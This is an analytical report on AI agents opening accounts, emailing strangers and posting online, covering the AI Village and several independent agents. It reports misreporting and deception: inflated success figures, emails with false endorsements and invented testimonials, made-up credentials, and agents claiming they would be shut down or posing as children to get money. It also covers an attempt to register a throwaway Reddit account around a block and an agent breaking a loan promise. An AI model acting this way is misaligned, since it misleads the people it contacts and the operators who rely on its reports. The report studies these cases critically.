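
### The plan for Reddit

In the second week, Claude Opus 4.1 built its own screener, which covered six countries and more than 15 programmes, and published it on Netlify behind a password. To find users, the agents prepared a Reddit campaign for 27 October. They wrote a separate message for each community, tagged the links to count visitors from each post, and set up a spreadsheet to coordinate the work. They scheduled the launch for 2 p.m., when the Village also closed for the day.

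The agents do not seem to have checked first whether any of them could open Reddit. Its network security had blocked GPT-4o in April and the survey team in September, and all six members of the survey team were still in the Village. Their notes may no longer have mentioned the block, or the agents may have expected a human helper to do the posting. Opus's screener was also password-protected, so Reddit users could not have used it unless the agents removed the password or included it in their posts.

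The agents had assigned the posting to Grok 4. When Reddit blocked it, Grok 4 asked for a human helper, but nobody came before the day ended at 2:01 p.m. If Grok 4 waited until the scheduled launch to try, a volunteer had about a minute to respond. AI Digest's *Grok 4* dates the attempt to the following morning, so the agent may have tried on both days.

Grok 4 was poorly suited to the job. It often spent sessions of 20 to 30 minutes failing to type a web address or press Enter. It left the Village on 29 October, and Tekofsky writes that staff retired it because it could not work out how to call the Village's tools.

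### The "throw-away account"

At about 10:10 a.m. on 28 October, Zak told the agents that human helpers might not be available. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each started a computer session to post on Reddit themselves. All three got the notice "Your request has been blocked by network security."

At 10:18 one agent reported that it had tried both the new and old versions of Reddit's site "to register a throw-away account". Reddit immediately showed the notice instead of the sign-up form. The agent concluded that Reddit was filtering traffic from the Village's machines, "matching Claude Haiku's earlier finding".

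AI Digest quotes this message without naming the agent that wrote it. The mention of Haiku rules out Haiku itself, which leaves seven agents. Gemini and Opus 4.1 are the most likely to have written it, since AI Digest names them among the agents that tried to post directly, but that list may be incomplete. If Gemini wrote the message, it was trying to return to Reddit, which had reportedly banned it by September.

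On Reddit, a throwaway is an account that someone opens for one purpose and then abandons, often to keep a post separate from their usual name. The agent did not explain why it wanted one. It may have been testing the block, since a new account would get through if Reddit was blocking particular accounts but not if it was blocking the Village's internet address. The agent did correctly conclude from the attempt which kind of block it was. But it probably meant to use the account for posting, because the campaign was waiting and Zak had just told the agents not to count on a human to post for them.

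A throwaway account would have been a poor way to run the campaign because it would have started with no karma, the problem o1 had tried to solve in April. That never mattered, because Reddit refused the connection before the agent could enter any account details or encounter a CAPTCHA or an emailed code.

The agents accepted the refusal. AI Digest mentions no attempt to reach Reddit through a different internet address, a common way around such a block. Gemini cited the "Sunk Cost Trap", a phrase from a week in September and October when the agents had coached one another out of repeating failed actions, and told everyone to email charities and other non-profits instead.

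According to Grok 4's notes, the Reddit blocks occurred between 10:12 and 10:25 and the first emails went out at about 10:20, so the agents spent roughly a quarter of an hour on Reddit that morning. By the end of the day they had written to more than 50 organisations, and the campaign later contributed to stricter rules on outreach.

### Locked out of GitHub

The agents spent 31 October, the last day of the goal, on a login problem. An automated publishing script in o3's code repository on GitHub needed two extra spaces in one line. The agents could read the file but could not save the change. GitHub's web editor seemed to accept their edits and then lost them, while the command line required a login that none of them had. GPT-5 tried to sign in to GitHub but had no password. o3 generated six access tokens, which stand in for a password, but none of them worked.

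The agents blamed GitHub's copy button, which they believed was cutting the 40-character tokens to between 37 and 39 characters. But GitHub also rejected the sixth token, which had all 40. The agents may have copied the tokens wrongly. A week earlier, they had broken the link to the Brazil document by writing "1ZGoo" instead of "1ZGo" in its address.

Gemini asked for a human helper at 1:52 p.m., and the agents cancelled the request eight minutes later when their day ended. As with the Reddit launch, this left little time for anyone to answer.

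Tekofsky's list of what each agent received in 2025 does not include a GitHub account or web host. It is unclear whether the October failures prompted staff to supply them later, but either would have saved the agents a lot of time.

### Ten Substack accounts

The agents spent the first half of November on a daily puzzle game. On 17 November Binksmith gave them the goal "Start a Substack and join the blogosphere", which explicitly required an account, whereas with JustGiving the agents had to infer that they needed one. According to AI Digest's *Start a Substack and join the blogosphere* (2025), Binksmith told each agent to create its own blog, write on any topic and build an audience independently. He particularly wanted posts that responded to other bloggers.

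Most of the agents had trouble getting in. AI Digest mentions CAPTCHAs, missing sign-in buttons and "verification loops", presumably meaning the site kept sending agents back to a check they had already completed. It does not describe how any agent got past these obstacles or report any request for human help. Those that used the "Sign in with Google" button would have skipped much of the form.

Seven of the probably eight agents in the Village that day had published a first post within 38 minutes of starting work. The AI-written summary places this in the evening, but the entry's time of 18:38 is in Coordinated Universal Time, so it was 10:38 a.m. in California. GPT-5.1's post appeared on its profile, but the direct link led to a "not found" page.

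Zack M. Davis, a blogger who followed the Village, counted ten agents' Substacks in *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025). Two belonged to later arrivals, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Many of the agents soon stopped posting. By 27 November, o3 and GPT-5 had published nothing since the first day, and GPT-5.1 nothing since the 19th. Much of the Village had gone back to o3's broken publishing script from October. One spectator told Davis that o3 had "somehow" lured the other agents into helping.

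Staff let this continue, in line with their usual policy. They write on the AI Village blog that they sometimes step in when agents drift far from a goal, but often hold back to see what happens.

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), a survey of long-running tests of AI agents, lists launching a Substack among the Village's achievements and describes the human role as "setup-only". That fits the Substack sign-ups, since staff had supplied the Google accounts and then left the agents to register, but it fits the Village as a whole less well. Zak had paid for the survey plan in September, and in October Binksmith interrupted the poverty goal to tell the agents that their Brazil link was still broken and that they should divide up the work.

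### Messages from readers

Substack lets readers comment on posts and send direct messages to a blog's writer. The accounts therefore gave strangers a new way to contact the agents, less than three months after staff closed the group chat to viewers.

Claude Opus 4.5 joined the Village on 25 November, and the next day it found a message from a reader called Anomie. According to Davis, Anomie said it was "most vital" to remember two lines from W. B. Yeats's "The Second Coming", and that they would soon be important. Opus 4.5 saved the lines in its memory under the heading "CRITICAL". The request was harmless, but Anomie had no authority over the agent and gave no reason, and a less friendly stranger could have sent an instruction the same way.

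Davis then commented on Opus 4.5's blog, asking whether its training to follow instructions made it too gullible for long tasks among people and agents who might say anything to it. Opus 4.5 called this an "incisive critique" and later wrote a post about it.

### Comments on other people's blogs

On 19 November, two days into the goal, Claude Haiku 4.5 began leading a campaign to comment on outside blogs about data and web analytics. The comments described how the agents' dashboard in Umami, a tool that counts website visits, had shown one visitor when, by the agents' account, there had been 121. The agents looked for suitable blogs, registered on the platforms that required it and left comments.

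This took them beyond the account Binksmith had told them to create. Binksmith had asked for posts that responded to other bloggers. Comments could be a modest version of that, but these were closer to promotion than conversation, because the agents started with their own story and then looked for places to post it. AI Digest does not name the blogs or platforms, give the number of new accounts, or mention whether the comments identified their writers as AI agents. It also does not report any site removing a comment or closing an account.

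AI Digest says the campaign met "persistent barriers". Every major platform required a login, many blogs were behind paywalls, and blog owners had often turned comments off. In the same summary, AI Digest credits the agents with "50 nodes with a 100% success rate", where a node seems to mean one placement of the story.

These statements can both be true if the agents counted only the places where they were able to comment. For example, if they looked at 200 blogs, found 150 closed to them and commented on the other 50, they could report 100% success despite reaching only a quarter of the blogs. AI Digest does not say how many blogs the agents examined, so it is hard to tell from the 100% figure how well websites kept them out.

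The agents could have posted fifty comments in the time available. Haiku has averaged 189 computer actions an hour over its whole stay in the Village, according to AI Digest's *Claude Haiku 4.5*. If registering and posting a comment took about 40 actions in total, one agent could post between four and five comments an hour, and fifty in about 11 hours. Several agents sharing the work could have done it faster.

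It is less certain that all fifty comments appeared. Many blogs hold a new user's comment until the owner approves it, so an agent may see a confirmation message for a comment that readers can't see. In April, some of o1's Reddit comments had been visible only to o1. The figure of fifty also probably came from the agents' own chat messages.

Haiku was an unreliable source for such a number. AI Digest's profile of it, also written by a model, concludes that it "routinely reports success first and verifies later". In a later project Haiku announced 131 items from 10 agents, when the real figure was 81 items from seven agents. It corrected the number only after GPT-5.2 asked. Tekofsky found that the Claude agents generally had a similar habit of inflating their results when they contacted people outside the Village.

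Even careful agents lost track of comments. On 27 November, Davis reports, Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched its own blog for the comment about gullibility, which was on Opus 4.5's blog. Sonnet could not find the comment and told the other agents that this was a "false completion", their term for a task reported as done but not done. Opus 4.5 checked a Substack page that did not display existing comments and decided that it had imagined its reply. It posted a second reply, then found both on the main page, but its new post still described the first as a hallucination until a reader corrected it.

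The agents also disagreed on the number of comments under o3's farewell post. o3 saw nine, Haiku saw seven, and GPT-5.1 saw a heading that gave ten but could not find the comments themselves. They took this as evidence that they were living in "divergent realities", though something more ordinary, such as an outdated copy of the page or replies collapsed by Substack, could also explain it. If the agents could not agree on the count for one post, they were unlikely to have an accurate count for dozens of blogs they did not control.

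The agents probably got some comments published, but fifty is best treated as an upper limit. The campaign's effect on readership is also unclear. Opus 4.5, which joined the Village six days after the campaign began, had the most popular of the agents' blogs and gained 98 subscribers in about a week. Davis says it faithfully answered its readers' comments and messages.

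## Sign-ups under an approval rule in 2026

In autumn 2025 the agents did most of their outreach by email, using the Google accounts that staff had supplied, and only a small part through blog comments. After one recipient reacted furiously, AI Digest told the agents to stop contacting people uninvited, and in April 2026 it gave them a way to ask for permission. The rule does not mention registration, but it affects what an agent can do with an account.

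### The emails behind the rule

Over about two weeks that autumn, four Claude agents tried to send around 300 emails to non-profits and games journalists, according to AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* (2025). The emails promoted the benefits screener and then the puzzle game, and most of them contained false claims. The charity Heifer International had turned the screener down, but the agents told other organisations that Heifer had validated it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made up testimonials for the game. The agents had invented most of the email addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

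Staff did not restrict email at that point. In December they gave the agents the goal "Do random acts of kindness", and on Christmas Day Claude Opus 4.5 began thanking well-known programmers. The programmer and writer Simon Willison reconstructed the events from the Village's public logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025). The agent had already written to Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum when it chose Rob Pike, one of the creators of the programming language Go. It got an email address for Pike from GitHub, where adding ".patch" to a code change's URL reveals the author's email. It then typed the address, subject and body over three short sessions and pressed Send in a fourth.

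Opus 4.5 did not need to register anywhere to do this, so no sign-up check could have stopped it. It sent the email under the name "Claude Opus 4.5 Model", mentioned the AI Village and included a notice that the reader was dealing with an AI system.

Gizmodo reported that Pike posted a furious reply attacking the email and the AI industry's spending and effects on society. Willison objected that the experiment was wasting the time of people who had nothing to do with it. AI Village's November post had focused on the false claims in the agents' emails, but Willison thought this missed the point, because even if an email was accurate, no person had decided to send it. Willison also criticised the sender's name, since some readers blamed Anthropic, which does not run the Village.

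Binksmith replied that staff had changed the agents' prompt on 26 December to tell them not to send unsolicited emails. He said staff should probably have done so when the agents started emailing organisations during the poverty goal.

### Why staff relied on an instruction

Willison first thought an instruction was a poor solution when staff could disable the agents' Google accounts. He changed his mind because the agents can use their computers freely. Without an instruction, nothing would stop an agent from registering for a free webmail account elsewhere.

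The argument is sound, although getting another email account is harder than it might seem. A webmail provider may ask for a phone number, which the agents lack, and there is no record of a Village agent opening a second mailbox. An agent can also bother people without a mailbox, by filling in a contact form, commenting on a blog or opening a discussion on somebody's GitHub page. Removing email would therefore have closed off only one way of reaching strangers. It would also have prevented the agents from running shops or organising events, which Binksmith gave as the reason they had email.

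An instruction can cover all of these routes, but it works only if the models follow it. Binksmith reported that on the first day the agents were complying and had completely changed their approach.

### From a prompt to an approval tool

The rule later grew broader. Binksmith's December instruction was about emails, but by February 2026 Tekofsky was describing the rule as a ban on unsolicited messages to humans. The AI Village FAQ now says that agents need approval before they contact real people or post on "human-centered websites".

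Binksmith introduced the approval tool on 14 April 2026. An agent submits its message and the recipient, and staff approve or deny the request. If they deny it, a prompt tells the agent not to go ahead. Staff approve only messages that should provide substantial value to the recipient, because they had found that agents often overestimated that value or didn't consider it. A person now makes the decision, as Willison wanted. However, the tool appears to be a request form and not a technical barrier, so an agent could probably still post without using it.

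Agents do not need approval to reply to people who contact them first, or to contact AIs outside the Village. The rule also does not cover registration, since a sign-up form has no recipient and usually no message. An agent could open a Reddit account without approval but would need it to post its first comment. On a site built for AI agents, it could register and start posting straight away. The rule therefore gives agents a reason to prefer sites where few people will see what they write.

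### The personality quiz and Moltbook

The agents' first promotional campaign after the December instruction ran from 26 to 30 January 2026. Their goal, according to AI Digest's *Create and promote a “Which AI Village Agent Are You?” personality quiz!*, was to build a quiz that matched people to agents and then find people to take it. They put the quiz online within minutes, but on the second day they discovered that they had no login for Twitter, LinkedIn or any other large social network.

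Several agents had opened Twitter accounts in 2025. AI Digest does not explain what happened to these accounts. Sites had suspended some, and agents may have dropped others from their notes. AI Digest says agents spent days trying to reach social platforms but describes no sign-up forms or CAPTCHAs, so they may have spent much of that time looking for old passwords instead of registering again.

The agents promoted the quiz on a GitHub issue, a type of discussion page programmers use to report faults. The first outside visitor, paleink, told them that it was not an obvious place to find a quiz or report a result. The agents then made a feedback form with Google Forms, but restricted it to people with a Village email address, so another visitor was asked to sign in and could not get past the request. The agents removed the restriction 16 minutes after working out the cause, and the first response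 arrived 19 minutes later.

On 29 January Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried Moltbook, a Reddit-style social network for AI agents. DW's *Moltbook explained* (2026) reports that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht had launched it only days before. According to VexLint's *Moltbook*, an agent registers by sending a request directly from a program, without using a web page. It receives a link for its owner, who then tweets a verification code to prove ownership. The agent can do every step except the last, which requires a person with a Twitter account.

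For Sonnet 4.5, that person was Binksmith. The account was clearly authorised, because the goal called for promotion and the operator completed the registration himself. Sonnet 4.5 had some trouble formatting its posts, then talked with another user, Rally, who left six enthusiastic comments. By the end of the week, three or four people from outside the Village had taken the quiz, but AI Digest does not trace any of them to Moltbook.

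### A week on sites for agents

In late March Tekofsky gave the agents the goal of interacting with AI agents outside the Village. Within five days they had accounts or profiles on at least eight platforms, according to AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026). These included The Colony, which resembles Reddit; 4claw, a version of 4chan for agents; and the blogging site ClawPrint.

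These sites evidently did not set out to exclude programs, but the agents still had to keep track of their credentials. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost its key (a code that works like a password) for The Colony and spent a long time trying to recover it. Agents can also save made-up credentials. In an earlier staff test, o3 started with an empty memory, got stuck when asked to make a Twitter account, and then proposed an invented username and password. AI Village found that o3 was unusually prone to inventing such details and later forgetting that they were fake.

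It was not always clear whether the agents were contacting an AI or a person. They opened more than 20 discussions on the GitHub pages of other agent projects, which people maintain. They also tried to send NIST, the US standards agency, a comment on its work on AI identity. Email quarantines and web errors blocked them, so an outside Claude agent and its human companion helped them submit the comment.

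### Accounts for the 2026 fundraiser

At the start of April the agents marked the Village's first anniversary by raising money for Doctors Without Borders (MSF). Claude Opus 4.6 opened a donation page on Every.org, which passes gifts to non-profits. *AI Village Turns 1* (2026) lists the organiser as "Claude Opus 46 Model". The Google accounts of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 also have "Model" as a surname, so Opus 4.6 may have used the "Sign in with Google" button. As with JustGiving in 2025, the agents never handled the money.

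Two agents appealed for donations on the EA Forum, and both made it clear that they were AIs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 (2026) introduced itself as one of a group of AI agents run by AI Digest. The other account, Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026), identified itself as a bot in its name. It posted updates in an open discussion thread, reporting $65 from two donors on 3 April and $115 from three on 7 April. The forum tolerated the accounts, but readers' votes gave both updates negative scores.

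These posts came before the approval tool, when the instruction seems to have covered only emails and messages. After the tool was introduced, the agents asked for permission. In *$320 Raised for MSF!* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it and its teammates had requested approval for outreach on platforms "like Reddit, GitHub, or the EA Forum" and were waiting for answers.

Gemini published this on DEV.to, a blogging site for software developers. It listed DEV.to and Twitter as places where the agents were already permitted to post, but both are sites for people too. Staff may have approved them separately, or the agents may have decided that writing on their own profile was different from joining somebody else's discussion, a distinction the FAQ does not make.

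A bug in the tool lost all the requests that agents submitted on the first day, and Tekofsky fixed it on the second. AI Digest's summary of the campaign, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, describes the approvals as slow.

Some obstacles came from the agents' own assumptions. GPT-5.4 believed that it could not open a YouTube channel, but a supporter, Minuteandone, told it that it could. It already had the Google account that YouTube requires, and it was soon publishing the campaign's videos. Kozobarich noticed that the agents were generally hesitant to create social media accounts during the fundraiser. The approval rule may have contributed, since an agent that must ask before posting could easily conclude that it isn't allowed to have an account.

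GPT-5.4 had a Twitter account, but Tekofsky reports that it struggled to reach 10 followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds in 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro tried to post on Hacker News and on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people interested in AI. Tekofsky writes that Gemini was "miffed" to find that its writing didn't look human. If the sites rejected the posts for that reason, neither a working login nor help with CAPTCHAs would have gotten them accepted.

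### A stranger's signature

Gemini also had a Moltbook account, verified by someone who did not work for the Village. Near the end of the campaign, a GitHub user named AliKelDev made a donation, and the agents learned that this was the person who had tweeted the code for Gemini's account. AI Digest does not date the tweet or indicate that staff had arranged it.

This differs from a viewer solving a CAPTCHA in 2025, because the tweet Moltbook requires is supposed to identify the agent's owner, and AliKelDev neither owned nor ran Gemini. If the account had caused trouble, Moltbook would have turned to someone who had no control over the agent. The tweet was probably just a kind gesture, and AliKelDev's note on the Every.org page reads, "Anything that thinks is my brother." But it also meant an agent could get past the site's one human check without its operator.

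### 187,270 comments

Opus was the most active agent on ClawPrint. When Tekofsky wrote about the fundraiser in late May, the site had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments, and Opus had written all but 190 of the comments.

The agents had started using ClawPrint in the last full week of March. Even if Opus had commented throughout the Village's four hours each weekday from then until Tekofsky's article, it would have had to average about 16 comments a minute. An agent working from screenshots can't post that fast, so Opus almost certainly ran a script.

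Staff did not have to approve any of this because the rule does not restrict contact with other AIs. The rule protects people's time, and ClawPrint was meant for agents to read. Still, someone presumably runs and pays for the site, and people may read it too. There is no record of ClawPrint limiting Opus or closing its account.

### Why the agents raised less

The campaign raised $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of the $1,984 the agents raised in 2025. For much of the campaign they thought they were doing well because they believed the 2025 total was $232, which they had found on Claude Sonnet's old page. Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, the same day he introduced the approval tool.

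Tekofsky's main explanation is that fewer people were following the Village. Viewers, the main donors in 2025, could no longer join the agents' chat, and an AI fundraiser was less of a novelty. She also notes that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs.

The approval rule could have contributed to that choice by leaving sites for agents open while posts for people had to wait. But the timing does not suggest that the tool itself reduced donations much. The agents had raised $300 before it arrived and raised another $210 in the ten days or so afterwards, a similar daily rate. Kozobarich writes that the agents also worried people would not trust an AI-run campaign, and put more effort into showing that donations were verifiable than into finding donors.

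The time on agents' sites did bring in one donation, made jointly by a Claude Opus 4.6 outside the Village and "his principal Evan", who had met the agents during the March goal. The donor's username, edd426, had also appeared among the quiz-takers in January, so the donor probably already followed the Village.

### Since June 2026

Staff have supplied more of what the agents need, so the agents have fewer accounts to open. When some of the agents organised a gathering in San Francisco for 13 June, AI Digest assigned them an experienced event organiser, Larissa Schiavo, who signed the venue's rental agreement. A Partiful invitation page was up on the first afternoon, though AI Digest (2026) does not say who made it. A year earlier, o3 had failed Partiful's text-message check. On 10 June Binksmith also gave the agents a web domain and access to Cloudflare's tools for running programs and databases,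 and they had 13 services online in under 90 minutes.

The best-documented account since then belonged to Claude Opus 4.6 on Manifold Markets, a site where people bet on future events with play money called mana. It is unclear how the agent registered or whether the site checked it. AI Digest's article *The Ṁ5,000 Loan* describes how Opus 4.6 later borrowed 5,000 mana from a stranger, bet it on tennis, and then would not repay it.

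*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions* (2026), by a viewer with the username floomf2653, matches the events to the Village's recordings. On 6 August, the day before the loan was due, Opus 4.6 still planned to repay it, even if it had to sell its bets on the tennis player Jannik Sinner at a loss. It had realised that it had imagined Sinner winning two Grand Slam titles. At about 1:55 p.m. somebody broke into its account and sent away most of its mana, though people later judged the intruder's motives benign. floomf2653 does not explain how the intruder got in. The Village streams its agents' screens, so a password or key could have been visible.

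Other users then urged Opus 4.6 to pay. GLM-5.2, an agent assigned to look after the other agents' well-being, described their messages as a coordinated pressure campaign. At 3:57 p.m. Opus 4.6 changed a line in its notes from ignoring all spam to ignoring "ALL PRESSURE from loan campaign". The next day it refused to repay, even if someone else provided the full amount.

The approval rule did not fit this problem well. The agent would have needed approval to ask a stranger for a loan but not to reply to an offer, and floomf2653 does not say who contacted whom first. Any staff review would have considered whether a message was worth its recipient's time, but the harm came from a promise that the agent made through its account and then broke. The lender lost only play money, but the agent could have made the same kind of promise on a site that uses real money.

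The dispute also involved an older account, the Substack where Opus 4.5 had been writing since November. Manifold users were messaging Opus 4.5 there, and it was passing some of the messages on. On 7 August it reread one of these conversations, found messages it did not remember sending, and suspected somebody had impersonated it. The recordings show that Opus 4.5 had written them itself the day before.

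## Agents run by individuals and start-ups: a money-making test, a Wikipedia editor and iLands

AI Digest publishes records of what its agents do, and its staff answer for them. Agents run by private individuals and companies often have no public records and no one who answers for them. The only report of a sign-up may be the agent's own, and the operator may be anonymous.

### Ten dollars in 24 hours

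In September 2026 the security expert Bruce Schneier published two emails from AI agents in *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. The first agent called itself Tenner and said it was an autonomous instance of Claude. Its operator, whom it did not name, had given it a rented server, a cryptocurrency wallet containing $4.75, a limited budget for running the model, and 24 hours to get the wallet to $10.

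The operator also barred Tenner from using the operator's identity, forging documents, bypassing identity verification, or claiming to be human if someone sincerely asked.

Tenner's goal was to get money, and, as in the AI Village's first fundraiser, the agent had to choose the sites itself. Accounts with a payment company or a freelance marketplace clearly fit that goal. Accounts on discussion sites fit it less clearly, since they could at most help Tenner find customers. The rule about the operator's identity barred the kind of help the Village agents had relied on in the shop contest, when staff lent them Binksmith's details.

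After 20 hours Tenner reported that identity verification had not blocked it once, because something else always stopped it first:

- CAPTCHAs stopped it at Substack, at two services that manage internet domain names, at four servers of the Twitter-like network Mastodon, and at most servers of Lemmy, a network that resembles Reddit.
- GitHub and Hacker News refused its data-centre address.
- Hacker News let it register but then hid its posts from other users. Tenner discovered this when it logged out and found its list of submissions empty.
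- The Lemmy server lemmy.world deleted a post because the account was less than seven days old.
- Stripe, PayPal, Gumroad, Upwork and Fiverr would all have paid out after the deadline.
- Reddit's sign-up form needs a full browser, which did not fit in the server's two gigabytes of memory alongside the agent's other work.

Parts of the list are hard to reconcile. If Hacker News refused the connection outright, Tenner could not also have registered there, unless the site blocked only some attempts. The last two obstacles came from the test's setup, and a longer deadline and a larger server would have removed them.

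The absence of identity checks is also less surprising than the email suggests. Tenner had ruled out the payment and freelance sites, where such checks are most likely, because they paid too slowly. Tenner acknowledged that identity verification "never got the chance" to stop it. A week-long test might have produced a different list.

Tenner did find one place that was easy to join, a marketplace where AI agents do tasks for pay. It accepted a cryptocurrency key that Tenner had created 30 seconds earlier, without requiring information about who was behind it. But according to Tenner, the advertised rewards added up to about twice the money set aside for them. The only task that could pay out in time required a stake of $13.27 for a chance at $10.50, and Tenner had started with $4.75. The email does not give the wallet's final balance.

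### The complaint about honest bots

Tenner's main complaint was that websites offer no channel "for a bot that wants to be labelled". It wrote that it said it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, but that sites treated it exactly like a program that hid what it was. In its view, this encourages agents to hide that they are AIs.

Tenner said one of its three rules was to declare itself an AI. The rule it had listed was weaker and only forbade claiming to be human when someone sincerely asked. Either the operator's wording was stricter than the email's summary, or Tenner went further than its rules required.

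The complaint is fair about the early checks, since network blocks and CAPTCHAs give visitors no chance to say what they are. Some sites offer labels, such as Mastodon's setting that marks an account as automated, but a user can only turn it on after registering. Honest and dishonest agents therefore meet the same CAPTCHA. An agent that declares itself later may not benefit either, since o1 may have lost its Reddit account in 2025 because it gave its name in a comment.

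However, a site cannot learn much from a label about how an agent will behave. A spammer can easily add one, and a site that does not want automated posts has the same reason to refuse labelled ones. Before treating declared agents better, a site would need further evidence, such as a known operator who takes responsibility for the account. Tenner's rules barred it from naming its operator.

### A survey of sign-up forms

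The second email, possibly from the same agent, described a survey of Lemmy's registration forms. Of 477 servers that responded, 257 required a written application, and eight of those forms contained an instruction meant for language models, which might reveal themselves by obeying it. The eight servers had 67,110 of the network's 530,509 users, or about 13%, and included the largest server, lemmy.ml.

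The agent wrote that it had not applied to any of them, because answering a question meant for people was "the exact behaviour the question exists to catch". It also withheld the name of one server whose instruction was invisible to human readers, since publishing the name would have made the trap useless. This agent gave the clearest reasons for not registering of any in the recorded cases, but its own email is the only evidence that it did not apply.

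Schneier did not treat either email as an important finding. He called them "vaguely coherent" and guessed that the models had learned from their training data that he was someone to write to about security problems, as many humans do. When a commenter asked whether a person might be pretending to be an autonomous AI, he answered "Possibly" and said both emails read like AI writing. His impression supports the idea that a model wrote the text, but not that Tenner chose the sites itself or that the wallet and the deadline existed. The obstacles are believable mainly because they resemble the ones the Village agents met.

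### Operators who solved the CAPTCHA

Two agents have described a simpler arrangement in which the operator helps with the sign-up, each in a short, undated post on the developer site DEV.to.

In *My AI Agent Can't Sign Up for GitHub*, the first agent, Kuro, writes that it "decided" it needed a GitHub account. It filled in the registration form using a Google login and then reached ten rounds of picture puzzles, one of which was to pick the cup holding the most liquid. Kuro did not attempt them but asked its operator, Alex, to solve them on the screen, estimating that this would take about a minute. Alex solved them and remarked that they were annoying even for humans. Kuro then set up the profile and began uploading code.

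In *Day 4*, the second agent, AdamAI, tried to create a Reddit account so that it could read posts and argue with strangers. A CAPTCHA stopped it, and its creator solved the CAPTCHA. AdamAI then retrieved the emailed code from its own inbox, and the account went live.

Neither post shows the operator asking for an account. Each agent seems to have chosen the site, and the operator agreed by solving the CAPTCHA. This made the CAPTCHA an approval step, although the sites had not designed it as one. It was a weak check, because the agent had already filled in the form and the operator only needed a minute to solve a picture puzzle. But it did alert the operators to the sign-ups, which they might not have known about until later if the agents had been able to solve the puzzles themselves.

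Kuro argues that agents should leave account creation and identity checks to humans, since sites have good reasons to keep out automated sign-ups. It says that it cannot convince a server that it is human, "And I shouldn't try." The principle is sensible, but the GitHub sign-up only partly followed it. Alex solved the CAPTCHA, which showed that a human was present at registration, and then Kuro used the account. This was consistent with the check's purpose if the aim was to have a responsible person behind each account, but not if the aim was to ensure that the user was a person. Alex did at least run the agent he helped, unlike the viewers who helped the Village agents in 2025.

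About a month later, Kuro ran into trouble again when it posted on Twitter through a browser. Twitter flagged the account after two posts, and Kuro attributes the flag to its fast and regular behaviour. It then asked Alex for an API key, a code that a site issues so that programs can use its service officially.

### Tom and the Wikipedia editors

The volunteers who decide whether a Wikipedia account may continue also have to check its work. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent called Tom that submitted articles and added to others. Editors discovered that it was an AI agent and banned it. Tom then published several posts on its blog complaining about the editors.

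Tom named three articles it had written. They were about Long Bets, a site for public wagers on the distant future; Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model using a written set of principles; and scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to judge. Tom insisted that it had chosen the subjects itself and that its edits cited verifiable sources. It objected to being "interrogated about whether I was real enough to have made those choices".

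The editors had a practical reason to ask whether a person was directing Tom, since they could talk to that person about its edits and ask for changes. Otherwise they had to deal with the agent directly and could not know whether it would remember or follow what they told it. The Village agents, for example, sometimes lost track of accounts and agreements when they shortened their notes.

Tom's point about sources is relevant to the articles' quality, but it doesn't settle whether Tom was allowed to write them. An article can also cite good sources and misrepresent them, and an editor has to read the sources to find out. An agent can produce articles much faster than volunteers can check them.

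It is unclear which rule the editors applied. The English Wikipedia requires people who run automated accounts to get approval first, so a lack of approval could have been enough. The editors may also have objected to AI-written text, which 404 Media says volunteers are fighting to keep out. Tom wrote that its talk page, where editors discuss an account's conduct with its user, was now silent and that it could not reply. This suggests the restriction covered the talk page as well as the articles.

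It is also unclear what Tom's operator did. Creating a Wikipedia article normally requires a registered account, so Tom or its operator probably opened one. Tom claimed to have chosen the subjects, but this does not show who wanted it to write for Wikipedia. If the operator set that goal, Tom's instructions covered the account, even though the editors rejected it. If the operator only told Tom to do something useful, Tom may have found Wikipedia by itself.

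### iLands and the cost of running

iLands is an app where users create AI agents with names, personalities and long-term memories, which then act without being prompted at each step. The start-up PawLogic launched it in late July 2026. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, previously held executive roles at the Chinese technology companies ByteDance and SenseTime. According to PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026), a press release, the agents can work for people, hire one another and keep what they earn.

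An agent that spends all its tokens enters "Deep Rest", a dormant state from which it can recover. Ernie Smith (2026), who writes the newsletter Tedium, reposted Tang's explanation of the system. A thousand tokens represent about $1 of computing cost. New agents start with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and spend about 230 a day on average, so the starting balance would last an average agent two to six weeks. Tang reported more than 27,000 agents, 173 of them in Deep Rest, and said the company was covering much of the cost.

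This gives the agents a strong reason to look for paying customers. At Tang's rate, a $25 job would pay for more than three months of an average agent's activity.

Many agents looked for customers by email. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith describes receiving over a dozen messages in three days, most of them offering research for around $25. One agent, Leo Ashford, began by correcting a poem on Smith's website. Koebler's *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (2026) lists offers that included a $20 fact check and descriptions of surveillance footage. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who works on AI consciousness, counted about 40 emails in a week, most of them asking for donations or paid work.

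Some of the appeals were misleading. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that agents asked for $20, warned that they would be shut down without it, and sometimes pretended to be children. According to Tang, an agent that runs out of tokens can be revived, so the warnings overstated the danger.

Like the AI Village's emails to charities, these messages did not require a sign-up. The emails to Smith came from addresses at iLands.app, the company's own domain, so an agent could contact strangers without passing a check or opening a mailbox. Posting on someone else's website did require access, and on 11 September an agent called Valdris emailed Rascal, a news site about tabletop games, to ask for it. Valdris wanted to advertise a five-page adventure in the site's announcements section. *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module* (Codega, 2026) treated the request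 as more spam. Asking was better than registering and posting without permission, but the editors still had to deal with an unsolicited advertisement.

### Sign-ups on Mastodon

During the same weeks, the volunteers who run Mastodon servers reported a surge of automated registrations. Each server has its own administrators, who may read applications by hand, and no central company approves accounts.

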